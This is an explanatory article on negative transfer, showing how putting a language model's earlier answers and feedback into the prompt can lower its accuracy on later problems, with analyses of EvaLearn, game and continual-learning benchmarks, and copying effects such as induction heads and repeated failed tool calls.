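# How feedback on earlier answers can make language models worse at later problems

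## What a model sees when it is shown its earlier work

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict which piece of text comes next. A person or a program sends it some text, called a prompt, and the model answers by continuing that text. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, don't change between prompts. A model that got a problem wrong therefore has no record of the mistake when it is given the problem again, unless someone includes the mistake in the new prompt.

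Developers often place earlier problems in front of a new one, along with the model's answers and some feedback on them, hoping for a better answer to the new problem. This added material is the model's in-context experience. Sometimes the model then does worse than it would have with no history, which researchers call negative transfer. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the term in *EvaLearn*, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) in which models solve related problems one after another.

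### Prompts, windows and demonstrations

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, including both the prompt and the answer, that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares it to working memory on its documentation page *Context windows*. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that 2026 model, of which up to 922,000 can be input. If a problem, a worked answer and some feedback take up a thousand tokens, GPT-3 had room for one such set and a new problem, while GPT-6 Astra has room for about nine hundred sets. Space used to limit how much earlier work a model could be shown, but now someone has to decide how much to include.

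The idea that a model can pick up a task from its prompt goes back to GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called this in-context learning and compared three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the problem. A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, an earlier problem with its correct answer, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. Given a few English words, each followed by its French translation, and then an English word alone, the model continues with the French. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes the demonstrations as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training.

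### Records and feedback

In-context experience looks much like a few-shot prompt. The important difference is that the earlier answers are the model's own, so some may be wrong, and only the feedback shows which.

Write x for a problem, y for the answer the model gave and f for the feedback on it. The three together make one record. Before problem t the prompt holds

(x₁, y₁, f₁), (x₂, y₂, f₂), …, (xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁, fₜ₋₁), xₜ

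and the model produces yₜ. Feedback fₜ then arrives, and the new record joins the list. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024), in *StreamBench*, write the setting in nearly this form, and so does *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), where f is a numerical reward. If the list keeps everything, the answer to problem 1 is part of the prompt for every problem after it.

Here is a short invented prompt with two records and a new problem.

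> You will solve a series of word problems. Your earlier problems come first, with your answers and feedback on them.
>
> Problem 1: Pens cost €2 for three. What do 15 pens cost?
>
> Answer given: 15 pens make 5 groups of three, and 5 × 2 = 10. The answer is €10.
>
> Feedback: Correct.
>
> Problem 2: A straight fence is 20 metres long, with a post every 4 metres and a post at each end. How many posts does it have?
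>
> Answer given: 20 ÷ 4 = 5. The answer is 5.
>
> Feedback: Wrong. Dividing counts the gaps. There is one more post than gaps.
>
> Problem 3: A round pond measures 40 metres along its edge, with a lamp every 5 metres. How many lamps does it have?

The opening lines are the instruction. The pens and fence problems, each with its answer and feedback, are the two records, and the pond problem is x₃. The pens record has a bare verdict, which is feedback that gives only right or wrong, or a score. The fence record has a verdict and a critique, which is feedback in words about what was wrong or right in the answer. Replacing the 5 in the fence record with the correct answer, 6, and removing the feedback would turn the record into a demonstration. The pond needs 8 lamps, because a closed loop has as many lamps as gaps. The critique of the fence answer is true, but a model that applied it to the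 pond would answer 9.

Verdicts are common in research partly because they are easy to collect. Wu and colleagues point to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products, and argue that the full correct answer is often too expensive to obtain for every problem. They turn the verdict into words before putting it in the prompt, since a language model takes text. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of feedback, from none, to the output of running a program, to a critique by a language model, to a check against the known answer. The critic can be the same model that wrote the answer, in which case the feedback may be wrong too.

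The wording around the records also varies between experiments. The feedback template that Dou and colleagues print labels each earlier answer "Standard Answer", although their text describes these answers as the model's own solutions. If they ran the template as printed and filled it with the model's own answers, the model was shown its wrong answers under a label that normally means a correct one.

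A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, so y, the record of its earlier work, might contain the final answer alone, a worked solution, or the whole chain of thought. Commercial defaults differ, so two developers who both show a model its earlier work may be showing it different things. Anthropic's interface removes earlier thinking from the later turns of a conversation, except while the model is in the middle of using a tool. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, its models before GPT-5.6 leave out the reasoning from earlier turns by default, and the GPT-5.6 models include it.

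When the history outgrows the context window, or has to survive from one session to the next, developers add a memory, which is a store outside the model from which a program fetches records or summaries into later prompts. A typical version converts each stored problem into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, does the same for the new problem, and fetches the few records whose numbers are closest. Some systems store the full cases. Others have a model condense them into general advice, which *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of such memories, treats as a later stage in their development. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds an option that most designs lack, which is to fetch nothing when the stored experience seems unlikely to help.

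### Measuring the loss

Let A₀ be the share of problems that a model solves zero-shot, each one alone with no earlier problems in the prompt. This is the zero-shot baseline. Let A₁ be the share of the same problems that the same model solves with experience in the prompt. The loss is

L = A₀ − A₁

A positive loss is negative transfer. A negative loss means that the experience helped.

In an invented case, a model solves 60 of 100 problems alone and 52 with its history in the prompt, a net loss of 8 percentage points. The history might have made the model fail 15 problems it had solved alone and solve 7 it had missed, or fail 8 and solve no new ones. Somebody looking for causes would want to know which. Some of the changes will also be due to chance. Models usually pick each token with some randomness, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next with an identical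 prompt.

The baseline has to be the model's zero-shot accuracy on the same problems, each attempted alone, because accuracy can rise steadily from the second problem of a sequence to the seventh and still be below that baseline throughout. Averaging over a whole sequence can also understate the loss, since the first problem has no history before it and can show a loss only by chance. In sequences of seven, the length in *EvaLearn*, the average loss over the whole sequence is about one seventh smaller than the average loss over the six problems where the model had experience from earlier ones.

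### A retry and a later problem

A great deal of work on learning from feedback concerns a different situation, the retry, in which the model makes a new attempt at the same problem. Tu and colleagues study this case, and in the notation above their prompt is

x, (y₁, f₁), (y₂, f₂), …, (yₖ, fₖ)

with one problem at the front and every answer and every piece of feedback about that problem. The resemblance to the earlier formula is close, and people do run the two together, but the feedback does very different work in each. Suppose a model picks option B on a four-way multiple-choice question and gets the verdict "wrong". On a retry the verdict removes B and leaves three options. On the next question it carries no direct information about B at all. Whatever the model can use there has to be something more general, such as a method or a common slip.

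Retries also raise accuracy even when the model learns nothing from its failures. If a model solves a problem half the time at random, and a verdict lets it stop at the first success, it will succeed within four attempts about 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). To distinguish this effect from learning, Zhao and colleagues report success on the first attempt separately from success within four.

Negative transfer, as defined above, concerns a later, different problem, but retry experiments are still relevant because they can isolate a cause. When the problem stays fixed, a researcher can change only the earlier answer or only the verdict, and any systematic change in the new attempt must come from that edit. When the problem changes, a poor match between the old and new problems is always another possible explanation. Retry experiments alone cannot establish how large the same effect is on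 a different problem.

### Why people expected experience to help

Early on, researchers had good reasons to show models their mistakes. Retraining a large model is expensive, in-context learning had shown that a prompt alone can change what a model does, and people learn from being corrected.

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022), the first of the influential systems, used feedback on earlier questions to help GPT-3 with later ones. In a typical misreading, GPT-3 was asked for a word similar to "good", took the question to be about sound, and answered "wood". A user could then explain that "similar to" means similar in meaning, and the system would save the question and the explanation. When someone later asked for a word similar to "surprised", the system found the earlier question and added its explanation to the prompt. The paper assumes that a model makes similar errors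 on similar inputs, so feedback on one can help with another. The system also includes a gate for ignoring feedback that turns out to be irrelevant. Its memory held the question and the user's correction but not the model's wrong answer. Wu and colleagues stored the answer as well when they adapted the method for *StreamBench*.

In March 2023 the same four researchers, with twelve others, published *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a method in which a single model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, for up to four rounds. They wanted the critiques to be specific and to propose an action. For example, if a slow program adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the model should point out the loop and suggest the formula n(n+1)/2. All the earlier drafts and critiques stay in the prompt so that the model can "learn from past mistakes and avoid repeating them".

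*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which appeared the same month, addressed the problem that a bare verdict does not show which step of a long attempt went wrong. In this system, one model attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model reads both and writes a short reflection on what to do differently. The reflection is stored in a memory, usually limited to between one and three entries, and included in the prompt for the next try at the same task. Shinn and colleagues compared the reflection to a gradient, the signal used in ordinary training to adjust a model's weights, although the reflection is in words and the weights do not change. They acknowledged that the method depends on the model judging its own work well and has no formal guarantee, and they expected it to improve as models did.

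Two of the three founding examples were about retrying the same problem, but later designers applied the idea to new problems. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) describes that step in ExpeL, a system that draws general lessons from past successes and failures and supplies them on other tasks. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) traces the development from *Reflexion* to current memory systems for agents (models that act in many steps with tools), and notes that Anthropic's "dreaming" is a commercial product that consolidates memories between tasks.

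Researchers have since proposed several ways in which the history could do harm. One is copying, in which text becomes more probable because it is already in the prompt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) identifies copying as a reason small models repeat failed actions. Another is anchoring, in which a new solution stays close to an earlier one in approach or structure, even if the wording differs. *Contextual Drag* (2026) describes flawed solutions in the prompt pulling new ones towards similar errors. A model may also treat an answer marked wrong much like one marked right. A lesson may fit the problem it came from but not the next, like the rule about fence posts at the pond, and *Learning How to Remember* (2026) links this problem to memories that match problems by surface similarity. The record may also be too long; Anthropic calls the decline in accuracy and recall as tokens accumulate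 "context rot". Where a memory stores the model's own answers, an early error can return in later prompts and affect the answers stored after it. One wrong answer in a prompt could trigger several of these effects at once, so a drop in accuracy is not enough to identify the cause.

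## How much accuracy falls: tests on sequences of related problems

*EvaLearn* measures negative transfer most directly, because it tests nine models on the same problems both alone and with a history. ByteDance's Seed group and Fudan University released it in May 2025, and it later appeared at NeurIPS. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

### The design of EvaLearn

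Dou and colleagues arranged 648 problems in 182 sequences of seven, so on average each problem appears in about two sequences. Each sequence covers one type of task: summarising, classifying, extracting information, logical reasoning, mathematical reasoning, or sequential reasoning (following a chain of steps, such as directions through a maze). The problems in a sequence resemble each other. For example, one logical-reasoning sequence consists of sliding-tile puzzles that differ mainly in grid size, the symbols on the tiles and the starting position.

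The problems started as questions that users had sent to ByteDance's model service. Four annotators kept only the questions that all four thought a person could get better at by practising on similar ones, and other people wrote harder variants. The problems in each sequence are in random order, so the seventh is on average no harder than the first.

OpenAI's GPT-4o grades every answer against a rubric, a list of requirements that a person wrote for that problem. An answer scores 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. Human checkers found more than 95 percent of GPT-4o's grades correct.

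Each model went through the problems under four conditions:

- zero-shot, with each problem alone in the prompt;
- three demonstrations before the problem, always the same three for a given type of task;
- all earlier problems of the sequence, with their reference answers;
- all earlier problems of the sequence, with the model's own answers and feedback on them.

### Results for nine models

The table shows overall accuracy in percent. The last column is the change from zero-shot to the feedback condition, so a negative number means negative transfer.

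| Model | Zero-shot | Three fixed demonstrations | Earlier problems, reference answers | Earlier problems, own answers and feedback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 55.7 | 41.9 | 48.2 | 46.4 | −9.3 |
| Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro (reasoning) | 57.1 | 51.4 | 54.3 | 51.6 | −5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.5 | 40.0 | 36.4 | 41.5 | −2.0 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 31.3 | 25.7 | 29.0 | 31.2 | −0.1 |
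| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 32.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.8 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 25.5 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking (reasoning) | 31.2 | 30.6 | 35.2 | 37.4 | +6.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.4 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 35.6 | +7.2 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 54.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 64.8 | +10.5 |

Stronger models did not gain more. Of the three with the highest zero-shot accuracy, all between 54 and 57 percent, two had the largest losses of any model and the third had the largest gain. Tu and colleagues found that models with higher initial accuracy improve more with feedback, but their models were retrying the same problem. In their coding tests, feedback from running the program on public test cases raised average accuracy from 66.4 to 75.0 percent.

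Dou and colleagues conclude that reasoning models benefit more from experience than other models do, but their figures don't support this very well. The four reasoning models improved by an average of 0.5 points, and the five others by 1.4. If anything, the results differ by developer. Both Claude models gained, and none of the four models from DeepSeek and ByteDance (which makes Doubao) did, though with nine models that could easily be coincidence.

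Some models' accuracy fell more on single types of task than it did overall. Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro fell from 73.3 to 55.5 percent on sequential reasoning, the biggest drop in the results. Summarisation got worse for seven of the nine models, though mostly by a few points. Mathematical reasoning got better for seven of the nine, with GPT-4o rising from 43.3 to 61.3 percent, and worse for DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro. Dou and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that feedback can point to the step that went wrong in mathematics because the steps are clear, while summarising depends more on what the model learned in training.

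The table below breaks down DeepSeek-R1's results by type of task. The last column gives each type's share of the overall loss in accuracy, weighted by how many positions it fills in the sequences.

| Type of task | Problems | Zero-shot | With feedback | Change | Points of overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 360 | 41.7 | 29.6 | −12.1 | 6.8 |
| Sequential reasoning | 60 | 66.7 | 51.3 | −15.4 | 1.4 |
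| Classification | 48 | 89.6 | 79.1 | −10.5 | 0.7 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 60 | 78.3 | 74.8 | −3.5 | 0.3 |
| Extraction | 60 | 48.3 | 48.7 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Summarisation | 60 | 86.7 | 89.3 | +2.6 | −0.2 |

Logical reasoning makes up more than half the benchmark and accounts for about seven of the 9.3 lost points. (The column adds up to 9.0 rather than 9.3 because the zero-shot average counts each problem once, while the feedback average counts each place in a sequence, which shifts the weights a little.) If all six types counted equally, DeepSeek-R1 would lose 6.4 points and Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro 7.1, so which model loses the most depends on the mix of tasks.

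### Noise and the choice of metric

The result tables contain no confidence intervals, so a reader has to estimate the noise. The standard error of a measured share p on n problems is about √(p(1 − p)/n). DeepSeek-R1's zero-shot score on sequential reasoning, 67 percent on 60 problems, has a standard error of about 6 points, and its feedback score has a similar one. The fall of 15.4 points is roughly twice the standard error of the difference. That would be fairly good evidence if it were the only comparison, but nine models and six types of task make 54 comparisons, and two or three of them would differ by that many standard errors by chance even if history had no effect.

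The overall figures are more reliable. The standard error of the difference is 2 to 3 points, depending on whether repeated uses of a problem count as independent. DeepSeek-R1's loss is more than three times the standard error, and Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro's is about twice. The gains for o3-mini and the two Claude models are also distinguishable from noise. The changes for the other four models, including DeepSeek-V3's loss of 2.0 points, can't be distinguished from zero.

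These estimates treat the two conditions as separate samples, although both use the same problems. Counting the problems each model solved only when they were presented alone, and those it solved only with history, would give a more sensitive test. Dou and colleagues released their results with the benchmark, so someone could do this without rerunning any model.

Excluding the first problem of each sequence, which has no history before it, should raise DeepSeek-R1's average accuracy loss from 9.3 points to about 10.9.

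Besides overall accuracy, EvaLearn has four metrics for how a model learns along a sequence: the slope of a straight line fitted to accuracy at each of the seven positions, the average position of the first correct answer, the longest run of correct answers, and the accuracy after leaving out the first few problems. The slope is informative together with the zero-shot baseline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the steepest overall slope, 2.08 points per position. The fitted line passes through the model's average accuracy, 35.6 percent, at the middle position, so it rises from about 29 percent on the first problem to about 42 percent on the seventh. The starting value is close to the model's zero-shot accuracy of 28.4 percent, as it should be, and the rise is consistent with learning along the sequence.

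The position of the first correct answer and the length of the longest run mostly reflect how good the model was to begin with. Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro gets its first correct answer at position 1.80 on average, second best of the nine models, but it does worse with its history than without it.

### Correct examples also lower accuracy

DeepSeek-R1's own wrong answers, which stay in the prompt and might mislead it, can't be the whole cause of its losses, because its accuracy also fell when the prompt contained nothing it had written. It scored 55.7 percent on problems given alone, 48.2 percent with correct reference answers to all earlier problems, and 41.9 percent with three fixed correct demonstrations. On logical reasoning, the three demonstrations lowered its accuracy from 41.7 to 23.5 percent, a loss of nearly half.

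The prompt was also far from filling the context window. An average EvaLearn problem with its reference answer is about 460 words, so three come to about 1,400.

How well the examples match the new problem may matter more. In the sequences, a problem has zero to six predecessors, three on average, the same number as in the fixed condition. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.3 points higher with the related predecessors than with the three fixed examples, which are reused for several hundred logical-reasoning problems of different kinds.

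For most models, feedback worked better than reference answers. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 36.4 with reference answers and 41.5 with feedback. Only DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro, the two models with the largest losses, did worse with feedback. Their gaps are 1.8 and 2.7 points, about the size of the noise, so they are weak evidence that these two models are unusually sensitive to their own mistakes.

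There is also real doubt about what the feedback condition contained, because the printed prompt has only one place for an answer, the one labelled "Standard Answer". If that place held the reference answer and not the model's own, then the models read evaluations of answers that they couldn't see, and EvaLearn never tested exposure to a model's own answers at all. On either reading the rubric gives a lot away. For a problem with a single right answer the rubric is a summary of that answer, and for one sliding-tile puzzle it spells out the complete list of moves. So the feedback condition includes the correct answers to many earlier problems, and a gain over zero-shot might come from those rather than from the feedback. (DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a later puzzle of this kind mentions a correct answer that "the user" provided, which fits both readings.)

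### Conditions that would separate the causes

A prompt with in-context experience differs from a zero-shot prompt in several ways at once. It is longer, it contains other problems, those problems have answers, some of the answers are wrong, and the answers come with feedback. To find out which of these differences lower accuracy, a researcher would add them one at a time and test the model on the same new problems at every step.

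| What comes before the new problem | What this step can show | In EvaLearn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The baseline | Yes |
| Unrelated text of the same length | The effect of length alone | No |
| Earlier problems without answers | The effect of similar problems in view | No |
| Earlier problems with reference answers | The effect of seeing correct answers | Yes, in two versions |
| Earlier problems with the model's own answers | The effect of its own mistakes and habits | No |
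| The same, with a verdict on each answer | Whether the model uses right and wrong | No |
| The same, with a critique of each answer | Whether an explanation adds anything | Approximately, with the rubric added |

EvaLearn therefore shows only that DeepSeek-R1's loss of accuracy starts at or before the reference answers. Any 1,400 words might have lowered accuracy as much, or the answers themselves might have mattered because the model copied their format or brevity and reasoned less. The existing conditions aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

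The steps also don't simply add up. DeepSeek-R1 lost 7.5 points with reference answers and 9.3 with feedback, but the 1.8-point difference doesn't necessarily measure the effect of its own answers. The feedback may have raised accuracy by several points while the wrong answers lowered it by more, which would give the same total. The step with the model's own answers and no verdict is important because it is the only one where the mistakes are present but not marked.

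A fair comparison should also use the same earlier problems in the same order in each condition. The lengths should match, which takes care because a model's own worked answer may be much longer than a reference answer. Each model should attempt each problem several times to show chance variation. Dou and colleagues spent about $4,357 on all nine models under all four conditions, so the four missing conditions would probably cost a similarly modest amount at those prices.

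### LearnArena: experience in games

In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of experience using games instead of questions. Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, played six two-player games, always against the 32-billion version. In one condition the model first read up to three of its own earlier games, which it chose itself, and in the other it read none.

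The smallest model got worse in every game when it read its past games. Its win rate fell from 0.30 to 0.11 in Checkers and from 0.45 to 0.20 in the board game Stratego. The largest model mostly improved, for example from 0.6 to 0.8 in Stratego. Hu and colleagues conclude that the ability to learn from experience emerges as models get larger, and suggest that small models treat a long and messy game history as noise.

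These results are uncertain because each win rate comes from only 20 matches, which gives a standard error of around 10 points. The fall in Stratego is less than twice the standard error of the difference. A rate of 0.11 is impossible with exactly 20 matches, so some matches must have been left out of the count. Still, the smallest model's win rate changed in the same direction in all six games, so chance is a less likely explanation for that pattern than for the change in any single game. In EvaLearn, DeepSeek-R1 lost more than any other model, although it has far more than 32 billion parameters. Together, these results suggest that size helps within one family of models but doesn't protect models in general.

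LearnArena, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues built on these experiments, can't measure negative transfer because it has no baseline in which models play without help. Ten models play eight games against the same 32-billion-parameter opponent. Before each game, the model gets a summary of the rules and the opponent's advice on three past games, and is invited to analyse those games itself. GPT-4o came first, with an average win rate of 0.75 in the results table and 0.70 in the text, but it is unknown how much of that came from experience.

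### Tests on models of 2026

Tests of learning across tasks have multiplied since EvaLearn, but the newer ones differ a lot in whether they include a run without experience.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) has 120 tasks from professional work, each a series of five assignments in which the agent must pass one to reach the next. Seventeen combinations of a model and the software around it went through all the tasks in one long run, keeping what they had stored. Each did this once with a single submission per assignment and once with feedback and a second submission after a failure. Sixteen of the seventeen completed more in the second setting, with a median gain of 5.3 points, but this is the gain from a retry with feedback. The paper notes that isolating what an agent carries from task to task would take a matched run that resets its knowledge before each one. The exception was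 DeepSeek V4 Pro running in a program called OpenClaw, whose score fell from 11.3 to 10.0 percent. An extra submission can hardly do harm by itself, so the drop is due either to chance or to what the agent had kept, and the design can't separate the two.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, did include the baseline. They ran models such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro through sequences of 12 to 120 related problems in six areas, once with everything earlier available and once with each problem fresh. Their measure of gain for a problem is the score with history minus the score without, which is the loss L with its sign reversed. To compare areas they divide by the room for improvement:

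normalised gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

All twelve systems improved overall, by 6.2 to 25.4 percent of the possible gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt improved the most, and this simple method did better than most of the dedicated memory systems.

The gains aren't surprising, because Asawa and colleagues chose problems where history helps. One sequence consists of 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure table names. An agent that remembers which table is which needs fewer queries than one that has to find out again for every question. This knowledge carries over between questions, whereas the solution to one EvaLearn puzzle is of little direct use for another.

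Even so, 16 of the 72 combinations of system and area show a loss, all of them in three areas: poker, work on a codebase, and the analysis of medical cohort studies. In poker, the agent plays 120 hands against simple programmed opponents whose style changes several times. Gemini 3 Flash won 197 big blinds (the unit of the basic bet) when it played each hand fresh and 95 with its history. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 fresh and 115 when it kept a notepad, but 340 with the full record of earlier hands. Its lower score with the notepad seems to come from the notes themselves or from the detail lost in writing them.

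Gemini 3.1 Pro's total over 19 codebase problems fell from 6.7 to 5.1 with its full history. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 41 big blinds at poker, but the standard error was 26, so the loss may be due to chance.

The published error figures also understate the uncertainty. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with history but only once without it, and the figures reflect only the variation among the five runs. A single run is an unreliable baseline in poker, where luck with the cards and a few big decisions can change the total a lot.

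One of the steps missing from EvaLearn is to show a model its own earlier answers without telling it whether they were right. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (He, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. It tested three small Qwen models on four problems in one conversation. The problems came from the same benchmark but were otherwise unrelated, and the earlier answers stayed in view without any feedback. Each model made four attempts per problem. The table compares average accuracy on a problem given alone with accuracy on the second to fourth problems of a conversation. AIME 2025 is a set of 30 competition math problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

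| Model | AIME alone | AIME with history | GPQA alone | GPQA with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 47.5 | 34.4 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.8 | 40.6 | 63.6 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.7 | 43.3 | 68.8 | 79.9 |

The same kind of history lowered the two Qwen3.5 models' accuracy by 18 to 20 points in competition mathematics and raised it by about 11 points in science. The models received no feedback, so neither change can come from learning what was right or wrong. On MATH-500, an easier set where all three models score 95 percent or more without a history, accuracy fell by about 1 point or less.

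History mainly made the models less reliable, rather than unable to solve the problems. The share of AIME problems that Qwen3.5-9B solved at least once in four attempts fell only 4 points, from 73 percent without history to 69 percent with it, while its average accuracy fell 18 points. A developer who tests each problem once would see the 18-point drop.

He and colleagues also sorted the conversations by whether the first answer was right. Across three mathematics benchmarks, later accuracy fell by only 0.5 points after a correct first answer and by 19.7 after a wrong one. Part of this gap comes from the mix of problems rather than from the wrong answers themselves. Because AIME is the hardest of the three benchmarks, it supplies a third of the responses that follow a wrong first answer and only 3 percent of those that follow a correct one. It is also the benchmark where earlier turns lower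 accuracy most overall. If a wrong first answer made no difference within a benchmark, the mix alone would still produce a loss of about 7 points in the wrong-answer group. Some of the remaining 13 points or so may be due to the wrong answer, and some to the difficulty of the first problem, which can leave a long, meandering solution in the prompt.

The same researchers tried a repair that doesn't change the model's weights. It acts on attention, which sets how much each earlier token counts when the model processes a new one. In Qwen3-4B, 39 percent of the attention in an early layer went to the model's answers to unrelated problems, as did 13 percent in a later layer. The repair trains 12,288 extra numbers that change how the model uses its stored internal states from earlier answers when it works on a new problem. On AIME, it recovered 11.7 of the 20.3 points that Qwen3.5-4B had lost,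 with a 95 percent interval from 3.2 to 20.8.

It is less clear why the repair works. In a separate test on the second problem of a conversation, the repair gained 26.7 points over the unmodified model. A control with the same number of trained values, which did not change the stored states, gained 15.0 points. More than half of the improvement may therefore not come from reading the earlier work better.

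## Copying: why an answer marked wrong becomes more likely to return

Copying makes a wrong answer more probable once it is in the prompt. Unless marking it wrong lowers its probability by more than copying raises it, the answer is more likely to return than if the model had never seen it. Two studies from 2026 measured these effects separately, and in both the answer's text had a far larger effect than the label marking it wrong.

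### How a model copies

A model's attention is divided among many separate units called heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a type they call an induction head. It looks back for an earlier occurrence of the current token, finds the token that came after it, and makes that token more likely to come next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction heads raise the probability of "sat". The sequence A B C A B, an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, shows the steps:

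1. In an early layer, another head adds to each token some information about the token before it. The C now carries a trace of B.
2. At the final B, the induction head searches for a token that carries a trace of B, and finds C.
3. The head raises the probability of C as the next token.

This copying works for any tokens, including random ones, and none of its steps depends on whether the earlier text was right. When Olsson and colleagues disabled induction heads in small models, the models got much worse at using earlier text. For large models they had only correlational evidence.

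Models can copy the meaning of a text without copying its exact words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues found a second type of induction head that copies whole words as units of meaning (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025). When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

Repeating a sentence also makes a model more likely to repeat it again. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated sentences such as "I love oranges" in the prompt of a 750-million-parameter model and measured the probability of each token. After a single earlier occurrence, more than 90 percent of the tokens were more probable, and their probability kept rising with further repeats until it reached a ceiling. The probability rose fastest for sentences that were already likely. This makes a model especially prone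 to repeating its own answers, because it generated them by choosing likely words.

Larger models do this too. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to nearly 1 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, just by repeating "Answer is A". They found strong self-reinforcement in every LLaMA model up to 65 billion parameters. They attribute this to human text, which has the same property. In Wikipedia articles, the more often a word has appeared, the more likely it is to appear again, so a model trained to predict such text learns to expect repetition.

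### The corrective gain

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Esmail Gumaan asked whether an error message is enough to overcome this tendency in an agent that calls tools, for example to look up a contact. When a call fails, the surrounding program usually adds the failed call and the error message to the prompt and has the model continue.

Write C for the prompt before the attempt, a for the failed call, o for the error message, and π(a | C) for the probability that the model writes a after reading C. The corrective gain is

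G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

which is the log-probability of the failed call before the failure enters the prompt, minus its log-probability afterwards. If the record works as intended, the call becomes less likely and G is positive. If G is negative, the record has made the model more likely to repeat its mistake.

Adding the failure to the prompt does two things: it puts the text of the call in front of the model, and it tells the model that the call failed. To separate them, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, o₀, which acknowledges the call without reporting how it went ("Call recorded."). Adding and subtracting the same quantity, log π(a | C, a, o₀), gives

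−G = [log π(a | C, a, o₀) − log π(a | C)] + [log π(a | C, a, o) − log π(a | C, a, o₀)]

The first bracket is the copying term, the effect of having the call in the prompt at all. The second is the meaning term, the effect of marking the call as failed. A model that used the error message well would have a large negative meaning term.

The logarithms are natural, and their unit is the nat. The average result was a rise of 1.03 nats for each token of the failed call. Suppose a call has three tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.2. The whole call has probability 0.2³ = 0.008, or odds of 1 to 124. A rise of 1.03 nats multiplies each token's probability by e^1.03, about 2.8, which makes it 0.56. The call now has probability 0.56³, about 0.18, or odds of roughly 1 to 4.7. (The paper describes 2.8 as a factor in the odds of each token. Strictly, it is a factor in the probability, and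 the two are close only when the probabilities are small.)

### Results for six small models

Gumaan tested six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. He made the failing calls by introducing errors into correct ones, for instance by changing the argument "name" to "contact_name" in a call that looks up a contact. He computed the probability of each exact failing call under each prompt, so the scores don't depend on random sampling.

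The table gives the results in nats. The two probability columns show how likely the failed call was before and after the failure was in the prompt, with the choice limited to that call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The last column shows the share of cases in which greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) produced the failed call word for word. This never happened before the failure was in the prompt.

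| Model | Rise in log-probability (−G) | Copying term | Meaning term | Probability before | Probability after | Exact repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
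| SmolLM2-1.7B | 13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

(For Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B the two terms miss the total by a few tenths of a nat, although they should add up exactly. Perhaps not every case was scored under every condition.)

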